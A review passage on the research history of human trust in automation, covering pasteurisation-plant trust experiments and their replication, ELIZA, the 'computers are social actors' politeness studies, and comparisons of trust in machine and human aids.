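Suppose capability and trust are both 0.9, and a fault then reduces capability to 0.5. Each trial closes 30 percent of the remaining gap between trust and capability, so trust falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 on the first trial, then to 0.70 and 0.64. After three trials the operator still overtrusts the controller by 0.14, although nobody has hidden anything from her.

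If engineers repair the controller at that point, its capability returns to 0.9 while trust is still 0.64. Trust then rises to 0.72, 0.77 and 0.81. Because trust changes slowly, it exceeds capability during the fault (overtrust) and falls short of it after the repair (distrust).

Slow adjustment can be reasonable, though. If a controller's results vary by chance, an operator who completely revised her trust after every trial would overtrust it after a lucky run and reject it after an unlucky one. Averaging over trials protects her from this but delays her response when the controller really changes. How much weight she should give the latest trial depends on how often real changes occur compared with chance ones, which the operators in these experiments could not have known in advance.

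### From trust to use

In 1994, Lee and Moray reported that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own ability to control the plant by hand, and manual control otherwise.

In his dissertation, John Lee reports that a time-series model built on trust and self-confidence accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. These figures are high for human behaviour, but they are not due to trust alone. The model also included a bias for each individual, a steady leaning towards automatic or manual control that the ratings did not explain. In a further experiment with different faults, the model again described the operators' choices, and the individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. Whether an operator used a controller thus depended partly on an opinion about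 automation in general, which had little to do with that particular controller.

Gao and Lee later built the comparison into a formal model in which an operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. Operators switch to automatic control only when this preference rises above a threshold, and return to manual only when it falls below the negative of that threshold. If the threshold is 1, an operator with a self-confidence of 5 who is using automatic control will keep it on until her trust drops below 4. Once she has switched it off, she won't turn it on again until her trust rises above 6. At a trust of 5 she could be using either mode, so a single measurement of trust isn't enough to tell which. Reliance can also stay the same through a large change in trust and then reverse abruptly after a small one.

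The model also accounts for whether operators can observe automation's performance without using it. Air traffic controllers can watch how a radar performs even when they don't accept its information, but people can judge a photocopier's sorting function only by using it. Gao and Lee assume that when operators lack such evidence, their belief about the automation drifts back towards what it was at the start. Under that assumption, first impressions matter most when operators can't observe the machine's performance, and they can regain influence even after experience has corrected them. This follows from the model, and the pasteurisation experiments did not test it separately.

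### Competence, harmless faults and the spread of distrust

Muir and Moray ran two experiments. They found that trust depended mainly on the automation's perceived competence. They also reported a strong positive correlation between trust and use, with operators doing by hand what they did not trust the automation to do.

Muir and Moray's operators trusted a pump significantly less after any sign of incompetence, even when the fault had no effect on the plant's overall performance. They trusted a pump less, for example, if it always delivered 10 percent too much. That error need not reduce the plant's output, because an operator who wants 20 litres a second can ask for about 18.

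The finding shows that operators judged the pump on its own behaviour as well as on the result for the plant. This fits the transfer function, in which a fault lowers trust even if output stays the same. An operator has reason to care about even a small, harmless fault, because she has to remember to correct for it and it may be an early sign of something worse.

When operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. If the pump failed to follow its target, for instance, an operator might begin to doubt its flow display too, while trusting the three-way valve as before.

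The operators' trust had good functional specificity between components but poorer specificity within them. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, much as people who have been misled once by a colleague doubt the colleague's other statements. This spread also has an engineering justification. Two functions of one pump may share a sensor or a power supply, so trouble with one is some evidence of trouble with the other, whereas an independent valve shares less with the pump. The ratings don't show whether operators reasoned about shared parts or formed a general opinion of the pump.

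The more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. John Lee's fourth experiment likewise found that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but it makes overtrust harder to correct. In the worked example, the operator learned the controller's current capability on every trial, and her trust fell to 0.64 by the third. If she trusted it enough to check only every third trial, and revised her trust only when she checked, it would not fall to 0.64 until the ninth.

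### Which came first

Muir predicted that trust would depend first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. To test this, she and Moray examined which of these ratings best predicted operators' overall trust at different stages of their experience. They found the reverse order. Faith was the best predictor early on, then dependability, and finally predictability.

The method shows only which answers correlated with overall trust at a given time, across a small number of people. It does not track one kind of trust turning into another. If everyone finds the pump equally predictable, predictability cannot explain why some people trust it more than others, even if it matters a lot to each of them.

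Jieun Lee set out to repeat the experiment in 2018 with 12 male students at Tsukuba. They trained for about ten sessions on average, until they could run the plant well, and then worked through all nine versions of it. Three let the main vat run dry, and Lee excluded their data. This left nine participants, one fewer than she had calculated she needed to detect the early link between faith and trust.

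The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for when Lee considered it alone. A value of 1 would mean the rating predicted trust perfectly.

| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Main experiment, plant without faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

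Dependability was the best predictor at every stage, so the replication supported neither Muir's predicted order nor the reverse order that she and Moray had found. Dependability was also generally the best predictor in two further studies, one with a simulated partly automated car and one in which engineering students ran the milk plant. In the study with engineering students, however, faith was the best predictor when participants felt that they understood how all the subsystems worked.

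Lee suggests that people have changed. Automation was much more familiar in 2018 than in the 1980s, and her participants had the pump on automatic 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 11.67 percent in the original. She also considers that her participants may have lacked confidence in their manual control, that they were all Japanese men, and that her plant ran at a default flow of 20 litres a second, whereas the original display showed 80. Given these differences, the two results cannot show that trust itself develops differently than it did thirty years earlier.

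Much of the table may reflect how similar the questions were. Participants rated how far they could count on the pump for dependability, and how far they trusted it for trust. If they treated these as nearly the same question, dependability would be the strongest predictor of trust at every stage, regardless of how their trust actually developed. The predictability and dependability ratings also overlapped so heavily that they were hard to separate statistically at two of the four stages. Lee ran separate analyses to deal with this, and dependability still predicted trust better, but those analyses cannot show whether participants understood the dependability and trust questions differently.

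The same problem affects Muir and Moray's finding about competence. In Lee's first study, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine versions of the plant. But the responsibility question was whether the pump does what it was designed for, and the competence question was whether it performs its function properly. Answers to the two correlated at 0.79. In both experiments, people trusted a pump that they thought did its job. Which wording predicted trust better is weak evidence that they valued one quality over the other.

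The effect of faults on trust was also less clear in the replication than in the original. Muir and Moray found that errors in control and errors in the display each affected trust. In Lee's first study, only display errors had a significant overall effect, with average trust at 83.0 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 74.9 when it was randomly wrong. Nine of the 12 students had noticed that something was wrong, but they could not say how errors in the pump's control differed from errors in its display. People can only lower their trust in response to faults they perceive, and an operator who cannot see the pump directly learns about it largely through its display.

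Trust correlated only weakly with the students' scores (0.18). That may be because the scores hardly varied, with an average between 88 and 97 percent in every version of the plant. Trust's correlation with time spent on automatic was 0.31. Both correlations are based on 324 ratings by the same nine people, so the evidence is weaker than the number of ratings suggests.

### Behaviour and characteristics in the pump ratings

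These experiments give little support to the claim that people give more weight to a machine's characteristics than to its behaviour. In Lee and Moray's data, trust fell on the same trial as the fault and partly recovered afterwards. In Muir and Moray's, even errors that did no damage lowered operators' trust in the pump. If anything, operators paid closer attention to the machine's behaviour than they needed to for the sake of the plant's output.

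The best predictors of trust were judgments with names that sound like traits, such as competence, dependability and responsibility. Operators formed these judgments largely from watching the pump, so the judgments may just summarise its record. None of these studies separated beliefs about the pump's character from its record, for example by comparing pumps with equal records that operators believed to differ in character. The inertia of trust does not settle the question either. An operator whose trust stays high after a failure may have decided that the controller is basically sound, or may just be averaging over many trials, and the 0.570 in Lee and Moray's equation is compatible with both.

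In some of the results, trust in the automation or use of it depended on more than its past performance. In the original experiment, early trust depended on faith, meaning the operator's expectation that the pump would cope with new conditions. The choice between manual and automatic control depended partly on the operator's general attitude to automation. Neither the faith nor the attitude involved attributing motives or a personality to the machine.

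The pump had no name, face or voice, so the experiments cannot show whether such human-like cues mislead people. Nor can they fairly test whether operators give more weight to a machine's behaviour than to its characteristics, because operators had almost nothing to judge the pump by except its behaviour, the instructions and their own prior opinions. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, came closer to testing this by comparing automation with supposed human partners in equivalent process control tasks. This changed who or what operators thought was in control while keeping the work the same.

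## 1966–2000: people respond socially to computers

The operators of the simulated milk plant were judging a pump that only moved liquid. Other researchers studied machines that used language, and were more interested in how people behaved towards these machines than in whether people relied on them. The best-known early example is ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s.

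### How ELIZA produced its replies

A user of ELIZA typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer, and the program printed its reply on the same typewriter (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions.

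The program looked for keywords in the sentence and chose the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I", for example, because he thought people who say "everybody" usually mean someone in particular. The program then compared the sentence with the patterns listed under the chosen keyword. When a pattern matched, the program copied part of the sentence into a stock phrase. The table shows how rules that Weizenbaum gives apply to an invented sentence.

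| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The user types a sentence | Well, you are very quiet today. |
| Delete the phrase before the comma, which contains no keyword | you are very quiet today |
| Exchange "you" and "I" | I are very quiet today |
| Try the pattern "… I remind you of …" | No match |
| Try the pattern "… I are …" | Match, with "very quiet today" left over |
| Add the leftover words to a stock phrase | What makes you think I am very quiet today |

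The program kept track of which stock phrase it had used and used the next one when the same pattern recurred. If the user later typed "You are tired", the reply might be "Does it please you to believe I am tired". The program also stored some sentences containing "my". If a user mentioned that her car broke down and several minutes later typed something without a keyword, the program could print "Earlier you said your car broke down". If it had nothing stored, it printed a remark such as "Please go on".

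The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 words. None of these steps uses the meaning of "quiet" or "tired", and the program would have handled a nonsense word the same way.

### What users made of the replies

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Users made the same assumption about the program, and so read a purpose into replies that had none. Heider and Simmel's viewers had done something similar when they attributed a triangle's movements to a single motive.

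In 1966, Weizenbaum reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that his program ELIZA was not human. He saw a danger in this because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. ELIZA had shown how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and he thought programs might also create an illusion of sound judgment. He proposed that a better test of understanding than keeping a conversation going was whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard. ELIZA would have failed this test because it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

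Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, told the most often repeated story about ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He retold the story in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and drew a much stronger conclusion, that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

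Weizenbaum's published evidence hardly supports the word "delusional". He did not report how many users thought ELIZA was human. He told first-time users to imagine they had a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never step out of that role. A user who followed these instructions would have sounded like a patient whatever she believed about the program. The secretary's request is also ambiguous. She may have thought the program understood her, or only wanted to keep her employer from reading what she typed, as she might have with a diary. The sample conversation in his papers is not an exact record either. The Eliza Archaeology project found earlier versions with different wording, which suggests that he tidied it for publication.

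### Replacing a person with a computer

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University developed a method that avoided some of these problems. They took an established finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. Participants did not have to pretend anything, and the conclusion did not depend on what they said about what computers are. Nass called the programme "computers are social actors", or CASA. Lombard and Xu (2021) note in *Social responses to media technologies in the 21st century* that the name refers to both the phenomenon and the method.

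Praise was one of the earliest topics. People usually find praise more believable from others than from the person being praised. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford, Nass (1992) reported that people apply this rule when they evaluate computers.

The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. Students tend to judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher herself asks than when a third person does. Nass and two colleagues published the test with a computer as the teacher in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney gave a fuller account in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999). The procedure and figures below come from *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), which reports a replication.

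Thirty Stanford undergraduates each worked with a computer that displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The experimenter said that the computer chose the facts to suit what each student already knew, but everyone saw the same ones. The computer then gave each student a 12-question test, marked 8 answers correct for everyone, and praised its own teaching. The self-praise made it obvious that a polite assessment of the computer would be favorable.

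The students then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, including competent, friendly and fair. Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in the next room, and ten on paper. The average rating was 5.6 on the teaching computer and 4.5 on the other one. Ratings on the teaching computer also varied less. The researchers had predicted this because honest opinions tend to differ more than polite ones. In a second study with 30 people, computers that used voices produced the same pattern.

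The researchers had removed most of the features that might make a computer seem human. In the text version, the computer had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" rather than "I", and never mentioned feelings. The participants used computers every day.

This is direct evidence of what people say to a machine, but only indirect evidence of what they think of it. If the students were being polite, the ratings from the next room were more honest, and the students who answered on the computer itself had no higher opinion of its teaching. In studies of trust, a system that asks users to rate it on its own screen may therefore collect ratings that are too high.

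### The specialist television set

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed this experiment and many others, including one that bears more directly on whether people weigh a machine's characteristics over its behaviour. Viewers watched programmes on a television set labelled either as a specialist in that kind of programme or as a generalist. Those who watched the specialist set thought the content was better, although both groups saw the same programmes.

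Labelling a television set a specialist affected viewers' judgment of the programmes, even though they could see the programmes for themselves. A set only displays what a broadcaster sends, so its label is no evidence of the programmes' quality. For a person, the title of specialist is usually some evidence of skill, as a heart surgeon has probably done more heart operations than a general surgeon.

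However, the result may have nothing to do with treating the television as a person. A viewer who expects a serious news programme may watch more attentively and notice more, just as Snyder and Frankel's viewers saw more anxiety in a woman once they expected her to be anxious. A wine label could influence a drinker in the same way. The television viewers also judged the programmes, not the reliability of the set, and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

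Nass and Moon also reviewed work on computer "personality". In one experiment, Nass and Reeves gave people a plain text terminal that phrased its commands in either dominant or passive language. Users with dominant or passive personalities disliked the computer with the opposite style. Wording alone made people respond to the computer as if it had a personality, but the experiment measured liking, which can differ from trust.

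### Mindless social responses

The participants in these experiments knew that computers have no feelings or intentions, yet they followed social rules towards them. Nass and Moon, building on work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, argued that people apply these rules mindlessly. A few cues, such as words on a screen or a familiar role, trigger a habit learned from dealing with people, and the user does not stop to consider whether it makes sense with a computer. Someone might thank a ticket machine in the same way, without believing that it has feelings.

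In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) begin with preschool children who look at a television picture of a bag of popcorn while an adult asks what would happen if he turned the set upside down. Many say that the popcorn would fall out. Adults know better, but Reeves and Nass argued that they also respond automatically to media as if what they saw were real. In their words, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". For most of human history, only living creatures behaved in complex social ways, so people had no need for a separate response to machines.

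"Belief" is a confusing word here, because Reeves and Nass did not mean that adults would say a computer has a mind. They contrasted the automatic response with deliberate anthropomorphism, which they said takes effort and tends not to occur when people are tired or distracted. Nass's use of "anthropomorphism" also changed. In his 1992 talk he said that his participants exhibited it, but his 2000 review with Moon used the word to mean a sincere belief that the computer has human qualities, and rejected it as an explanation.

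Someone who really believed that a computer could be hurt would presumably say so when asked, and might hesitate to switch it off. A habit of treating computers socially would have narrower effects and might disappear as soon as the person thought about it. It should also be stronger when people are distracted, just as Gilbert's observers corrected less for the situation when they had a list to memorise.

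The politeness experiment alone does not show whether participants responded mindlessly or believed the computer had feelings, because such a belief would also have led them to rate the computer more kindly when answering on that same machine. The case against belief rests largely on people's denials that computers have feelings, which are limited evidence because an adult may be embarrassed to tell a researcher otherwise. Still, the participants' denials fit the mindless account, and the ratings can be explained without a belief in a machine's mind.

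### Responding to the programmer

People who are polite to a computer may also be thinking of the person who programmed it, which would make their behaviour sensible. A user who reads "this computer performed extremely well" knows that somebody wrote the sentence and may not want to insult that person's work.

The politeness experiment counts against this explanation. The computer in the next room was identical, and both groups evaluated the same teaching program. Concern for the programmer's feelings should have raised the ratings equally in both rooms, but they were higher only when participants gave them on the computer that had taught them.

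Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people using a computer respond to the computer itself or to its programmers. All the participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If users normally respond to the programmer, mentioning the programmer should make little difference. The two groups responded differently, and Sundar and Nass concluded that people normally respond to the computer itself.

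Even when people treat a computer as the source, they may use social rules with it less than they do with each other. Most of these experiments compared one computer with another, which can show that people apply a social rule to computers but not whether they apply it as strongly as they do to people. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media inequality in conversation*, made that comparison. All their participants typed to a computer that gave scripted replies, but some thought they were writing to a person next door. Those participants did much more of what people do to establish a relationship than those who thought they were writing to a computer.

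### Heyselaar's replication

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people recruited through Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire. In the table, "spread" is the average standard deviation of the ratings for each adjective.

| Experiment | Measure | Same computer asks | Different computer asks |
|---|---|---|---|
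| Original | Rating | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Original | Spread | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Replication | Rating | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Replication | Spread | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Heyselaar no longer found the effect. Her sample had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, about a third of the original difference. She could easily have missed a much smaller effect, but her result is hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's claim that all people respond this way regardless of experience.

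Heyselaar attributes the change to familiarity. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that behaved socially was new to them. She suggests that people treat a technology as a social actor while it is new and stop as they get used to it. She thinks novelty may also explain the mixed results of earlier studies with other devices.

This explanation has problems. If new technology simply impresses people, it should have raised the ratings in both rooms of the original experiment, since the two computers were equally new. To explain the difference between the rooms, novelty would have to make people more inclined to treat a computer socially, which is a more specific claim. Heyselaar's list of successful studies also includes experiments from 2018 and 2019 with smartphones, which were no longer new.

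The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked. With ten people in each group, a difference must be nearly one standard deviation to reach statistical significance, so significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate the effect.

Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite on both computers because people now expect computers to share information over a network, and so assumed that the first computer would see what they typed on the second. Her ratings are compatible with this, because both averages are close to the original polite rating of 5.6 and not to the franker 4.5. But the ratings could also be high because Dutch students in 2022 liked the lesson more than Stanford students did thirty years earlier.

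A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but a continuing one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This makes the original result less likely to have been a fluke. It also complicates the familiarity explanation, because people in their forties have generally used desktop computers for longer than people in their twenties. The effect may depend on the technology people grew up with, not on how long they have used it. The difference could also come from age itself, if older people are more polite to everyone.

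Researchers have also found limits to people's social responses to newer machines. In *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate towards robots than towards people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. It is still unclear whether chatbots are different. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's result but predicts social responses to chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues.

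## 2000–2007: trust in machines compared with trust in people

Human factors researchers compared trust in machines with trust in people by giving both the same job, whereas most experiments on social responses to computers compared one computer with another.

### One controller, presented as a machine or as a person

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could delegate control of the pump to an automatic controller, which in one condition they believed was another operator. The controller was the same in both conditions, so any difference between them had to come from what participants believed about their partner.

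According to Lee and See's summary, trust developed similarly in both conditions and fell quickly when the pump's performance declined. Participants delegated more to partners they trusted more, but this link was weaker when they believed the partner was a person than when they believed it was a machine. After a fault that reduced trust equally, an operator working with an automatic controller would therefore be more likely to take back control of the pump than one who believed they were working with a person.

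In a second experiment, participants were more likely to delegate to the supposed person if they thought this partner would consider them untrustworthy. How they thought others saw them made no such difference when they delegated to the automatic controller. An operator who has been running the plant badly, for example, may assume that a human colleague would rather do the job himself.

Lewandowsky and colleagues explained the results by a difference in perceived responsibility. Operators working with automation may feel that they alone are ultimately responsible for the plant, whereas two people share the responsibility. An operator who feels solely responsible has a strong reason to take over as soon as she distrusts the controller. If a colleague will share the blame, she may leave him in control of the pump even though she trusts him less than before. This explanation is plausible, but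 there are others. For instance, an operator might delay taking over from a colleague because doing so is awkward. Researchers could test the responsibility explanation by telling some operators that they alone will answer for the automation's mistakes and telling others that its manufacturer will.

Believing that the partner was a person thus had little effect on how participants' trust changed with the partner's performance. It mainly affected how they acted on that trust.

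### Expecting near-perfect automation

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues at Cameron University compared human and automated help in a task of finding camouflaged soldiers. Students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each, and about half contained a soldier. Their aid was a "contrast detector", which they understood to be a computer routine that scanned each slide for contrasts suggesting a person.

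Before the task began, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) told some students that they would see the detector's decisions, and others that they would see the previous participant's decisions. They warned both groups that the aid was not perfect. Their paper, *A Framework of Automation Use*, reports how many errors the students expected.

| Supposed aid | Errors expected in 200 slides | Expected accuracy |
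|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | 14.19 | 93% |
| Previous participant | 46.17 | 77% |

If the detector and the previous participant then each made 30 errors, the detector would have done much worse than the students expected, and the person much better.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the previous participant was presumably another student with no special training, while the detector sounded like a tool built for the task. Students might have expected fewer errors from an experienced army scout than from an unfamiliar computer program. Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry, by contrast, reported in 1973 that people tended to start with negative expectations of automation.

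Students had high expectations of the detector but were still unwilling to depend on it. In another procedure, they saw its decision on each slide only after making their own. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides, and they chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's. Even among students who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own.

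A student who made 40 errors in 200 slides, when the detector made 20, would lose only about 50 cents on average by choosing her own decisions over the detector's. Nearly a quarter of participants in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Many others gave reasons unrelated to the aid's ability, such as feeling that they should earn the reward through their own work. Among students who relied on themselves, 44 percent of those with a human aid gave a moral reason of this kind, compared with 17 percent of those with an automated one.

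Like Lee and Moray, Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves. They added that people tend to overestimate their own ability, so they can reject a good aid even when they don't underestimate it. Lee and See cite an example from Liu, Fuld and Wickens, whose participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

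In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues reported three experiments with nearly 275 students that compared reliance on automated and human aids. The students said they preferred automated aids, but they were more likely to reject good advice from an automated aid than from a human one. Dzindolet and her colleagues attributed this contradiction to an expectation that machines work almost without error, which researchers now call the perfect automation schema. People with this expectation notice a machine's errors because they don't expect them, and then stop using the machine.

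But people do not always reject automation in this task. In a further experiment, students saw the detector's decision before making their own. They erred 27 percent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and her colleagues concluded from this that misuse was more common than disuse. These figures alone don't establish that, because anyone who sensibly follows a good aid will make more errors when it is wrong. The better evidence is that students relied no more on a detector that was right 90 percent of the time than on one that was right 60 percent of the time, which means their reliance had poor resolution in the sense used earlier.

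The results may differ because of when people received the advice. People who see the aid's answer first can adopt it to save effort, a tendency that Mosier and Skitka call automation bias. If they decide before seeing the answer, they can compare each of the aid's errors with their own judgment.

### What an explanation of errors changes

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, examined how students' trust in the detector changed as they used it. Students considered it trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector unless the researchers had explained why it might go wrong. Those who received an explanation trusted and relied on the detector more.

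An explanation could help in two ways. A student who knows that the detector can mistake a dark bush for a soldier may check its answer carefully on slides with bushes and accept it on the others. This would make her trust more specific and probably better calibrated. Or the explanation might only make the detector's errors less surprising to her.

Trust and reliance increased even when the detector's performance did not justify this, which suggests the explanation did not mainly help students separate good advice from bad. To test this, researchers would have to check whether reliance falls on the kinds of slides the explanation identifies as difficult and rises on the rest.

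Other results also suggest that errors do less damage when people understand them. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can lower trust more than a large constant error. An operator can often work around a known or constant fault, so continued reliance may be sensible. An explanation that only makes the detector's errors seem reasonable does not help the operator work around them.

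### Why the same error costs a machine more trust

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, reviewed research on both kinds of trust and argued that people expect machines to work perfectly but know that humans, themselves included, make mistakes. People therefore tend to trust a machine more at first than a person doing the same job. But an error by the machine is more surprising, so when both make errors, trust in the machine can fall below trust in the person.

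People may also draw a different conclusion from a machine's error than from a person's. Someone who misses a soldier may have been tired and may look harder next time, but a fixed computer program will miss the same soldier every time it receives the same picture. It is reasonable to take the program's error as evidence of a lasting defect, though not to assume that the program will also fail on very different pictures. People who judge the errors this way would blame the person's circumstances and the machine's nature. Their judgment of the machine resembles the correspondence bias because they infer a lasting quality from an act, but they may just think that the machine is broken, without attributing a motive or an attitude to it.

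Later evidence partly supports this account. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol gave people forecasting advice from either a human or a computer. After bad advice, participants rapidly abandoned the computer. Their reliance on the human fell by only about 5 percent, according to Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans*. But Prahl and Van Swol did not find that participants generally trusted one kind of adviser more than the other, so the harsher reaction to the computer does not seem to require higher initial trust. Participants could still have expected different things from the two, such as consistency from the computer and occasional lapses from the human.

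Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has contradicted the evidence for such a schema. This would make sense if expectations depend on the particular machine and the person it is compared with. The students' estimates of 93 and 77 percent were for a contrast detector and a fellow student around 2000, and may not apply to machines and people in general.

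### Good manners and reliable advice

Dzindolet and her colleagues varied what people believed about the source of advice. In 2004, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller reported an experiment that separately varied how a machine gave advice, which they called "automation etiquette", and how often the advice was correct. They deliberately chose a machine without a face, voice or gestures.

Sixteen people, some of them private pilots, used a flight simulator. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while also diagnosing engine faults. Automation helped only with the faults, displaying text messages about which engine readings to check. Its advice was correct for either 6 or 8 of every 10 faults. The experimenters tested each level of reliability with each style of communication.

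| Situation | Good manners | Poor manners |
|---|---|---|
| The automation has advice to give | It gives a five-second warning first | It interrupts without warning |
| The user is already making the recommended check | It displays no message | It displays the message anyway |
| The user has not finished the current check | It waits | It urges the user to make the next one |

Users correctly diagnosed significantly more faults when the automation was more reliable, and also when it was more polite. They performed almost as well with polite automation that was right 60 percent of the time as with rude automation that was right 80 percent of the time. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. Performance and trust were both highest when the automation was reliable and polite.

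Interruptions might have harmed performance even if nobody minded the rudeness. To check this, Parasuraman and Miller gave four more people general reminders, such as not to forget the engine readings. Some reminders interrupted the user, while others came with a warning or were withheld if the user was busy. Interrupting made no significant difference to performance or trust. They concluded that people react to being told to hurry up with something they are already doing, not just to being interrupted. However, an experiment with four people could easily miss a real effect, and, as Parasuraman and Miller acknowledged, general reminders are easier to ignore than specific instructions.

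They called the whole study preliminary because of its small sample. With so few participants, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that polite, unreliable automation and rude, reliable automation were equally good. The study also tested a narrow range of reliability, and good manners might not have compensated for automation that was right only 20 percent of the time.

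The experiment separates manner from accuracy, but it is a less direct test of characteristics against behaviour than it appears, because choosing when to display a message is part of what the automation does. A badly timed message can make a user lose her place in a diagnosis, while an advance warning gives her time to finish what she is doing. Automation that interrupts her work helps her less, even if its advice is just as accurate, so she has some reason to trust it less.

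Parasuraman and Miller set the automation's manners and accuracy independently, so users would be wrong to take good manners as a sign that its advice was more likely to be right. They might still make this mistake if, as Lee and See describe, they use etiquette to decide what kind of agent they are dealing with and then expect it to perform like others of that kind. For example, a user might associate patient, well-timed messages with experienced flight engineers and assume that the automation shares their skill. An overall trust rating cannot show whether the user believes this or just finds the automation easier to work with. Researchers could test this better by asking users to estimate how often the advice is right, or by recording how often they follow it when it is wrong.

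A later study, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), examined the same question using a different computer task and the same reliability levels of 60 and 80 percent. Trust was again higher with good etiquette, but bad etiquette produced better performance in some conditions. Etiquette may therefore affect trust more consistently than it affects performance. When trust and performance differ, trust ratings are a poor measure of how much the automation helps.

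### Three reasons for care

Lee and See are cautious about applying theories of trust between people to automation because automation has no intentions, the relationship is not mutual, and people often judge a machine's qualities in a different order than they would a person's.

Automation's lack of intentions matters most for trust based on purpose. Lee and See expected people to attribute motives to automation that speaks. If people do, they may trust a machine because of loyalty or goodwill it doesn't have. Lee and See based this prediction largely on research into social responses to computers, and did not report a test of whether speech makes people rely on bad advice.

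In the pump experiments, operators considered how their partner saw them only when they believed the partner was a person, which is one effect of the missing symmetry. Lee and See also cite a brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues in which people played a cooperation game with people and with computers. One brain region became active when either kind of partner cooperated, but another did so only when the partner was a person. Brain activity in a game is not by itself a measure of how much someone trusts a machine.

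Lee and See used the difference to explain why faith came first for Muir and Moray's operators. The operators had read a description of the automation's purpose, and they trusted the automation on that basis before they had seen much of its performance. Lee and See concluded that people start with whichever kind of information they have, rather than moving through performance, process and purpose in a fixed order.

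Lee and See did not think the order was a fundamental difference between trust in machines and trust in people. Members of a temporary work group must also trust each other before they have seen each other work, and may rely on job titles or a shared purpose at first. Someone might trust a new surgeon and a new autopilot for similar reasons, because she knows what each is for and assumes others have checked that both are competent.

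### Expecting perfection and responding socially

People expect machines to be closer to perfect than humans are, and they also treat machines like people. The two are compatible because treating a machine socially does not require expecting it to perform like an average person. People are polite to both surgeons and trainees, but expect far fewer mistakes from the surgeon. Likewise, a customer can thank a ticket machine out of habit and still be more annoyed by wrong change from the machine than from a clerk.

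The experiments also measured different things. Dzindolet and her colleagues asked students how many errors they expected, while the politeness experiments examined how favorably people rated a computer when they gave the rating on that same computer. Parasuraman and Miller's users could have expected a fixed level of accuracy from the automation and still found its interruptions rude. Its manners might then raise or lower their trust without changing the standard they applied to its advice.

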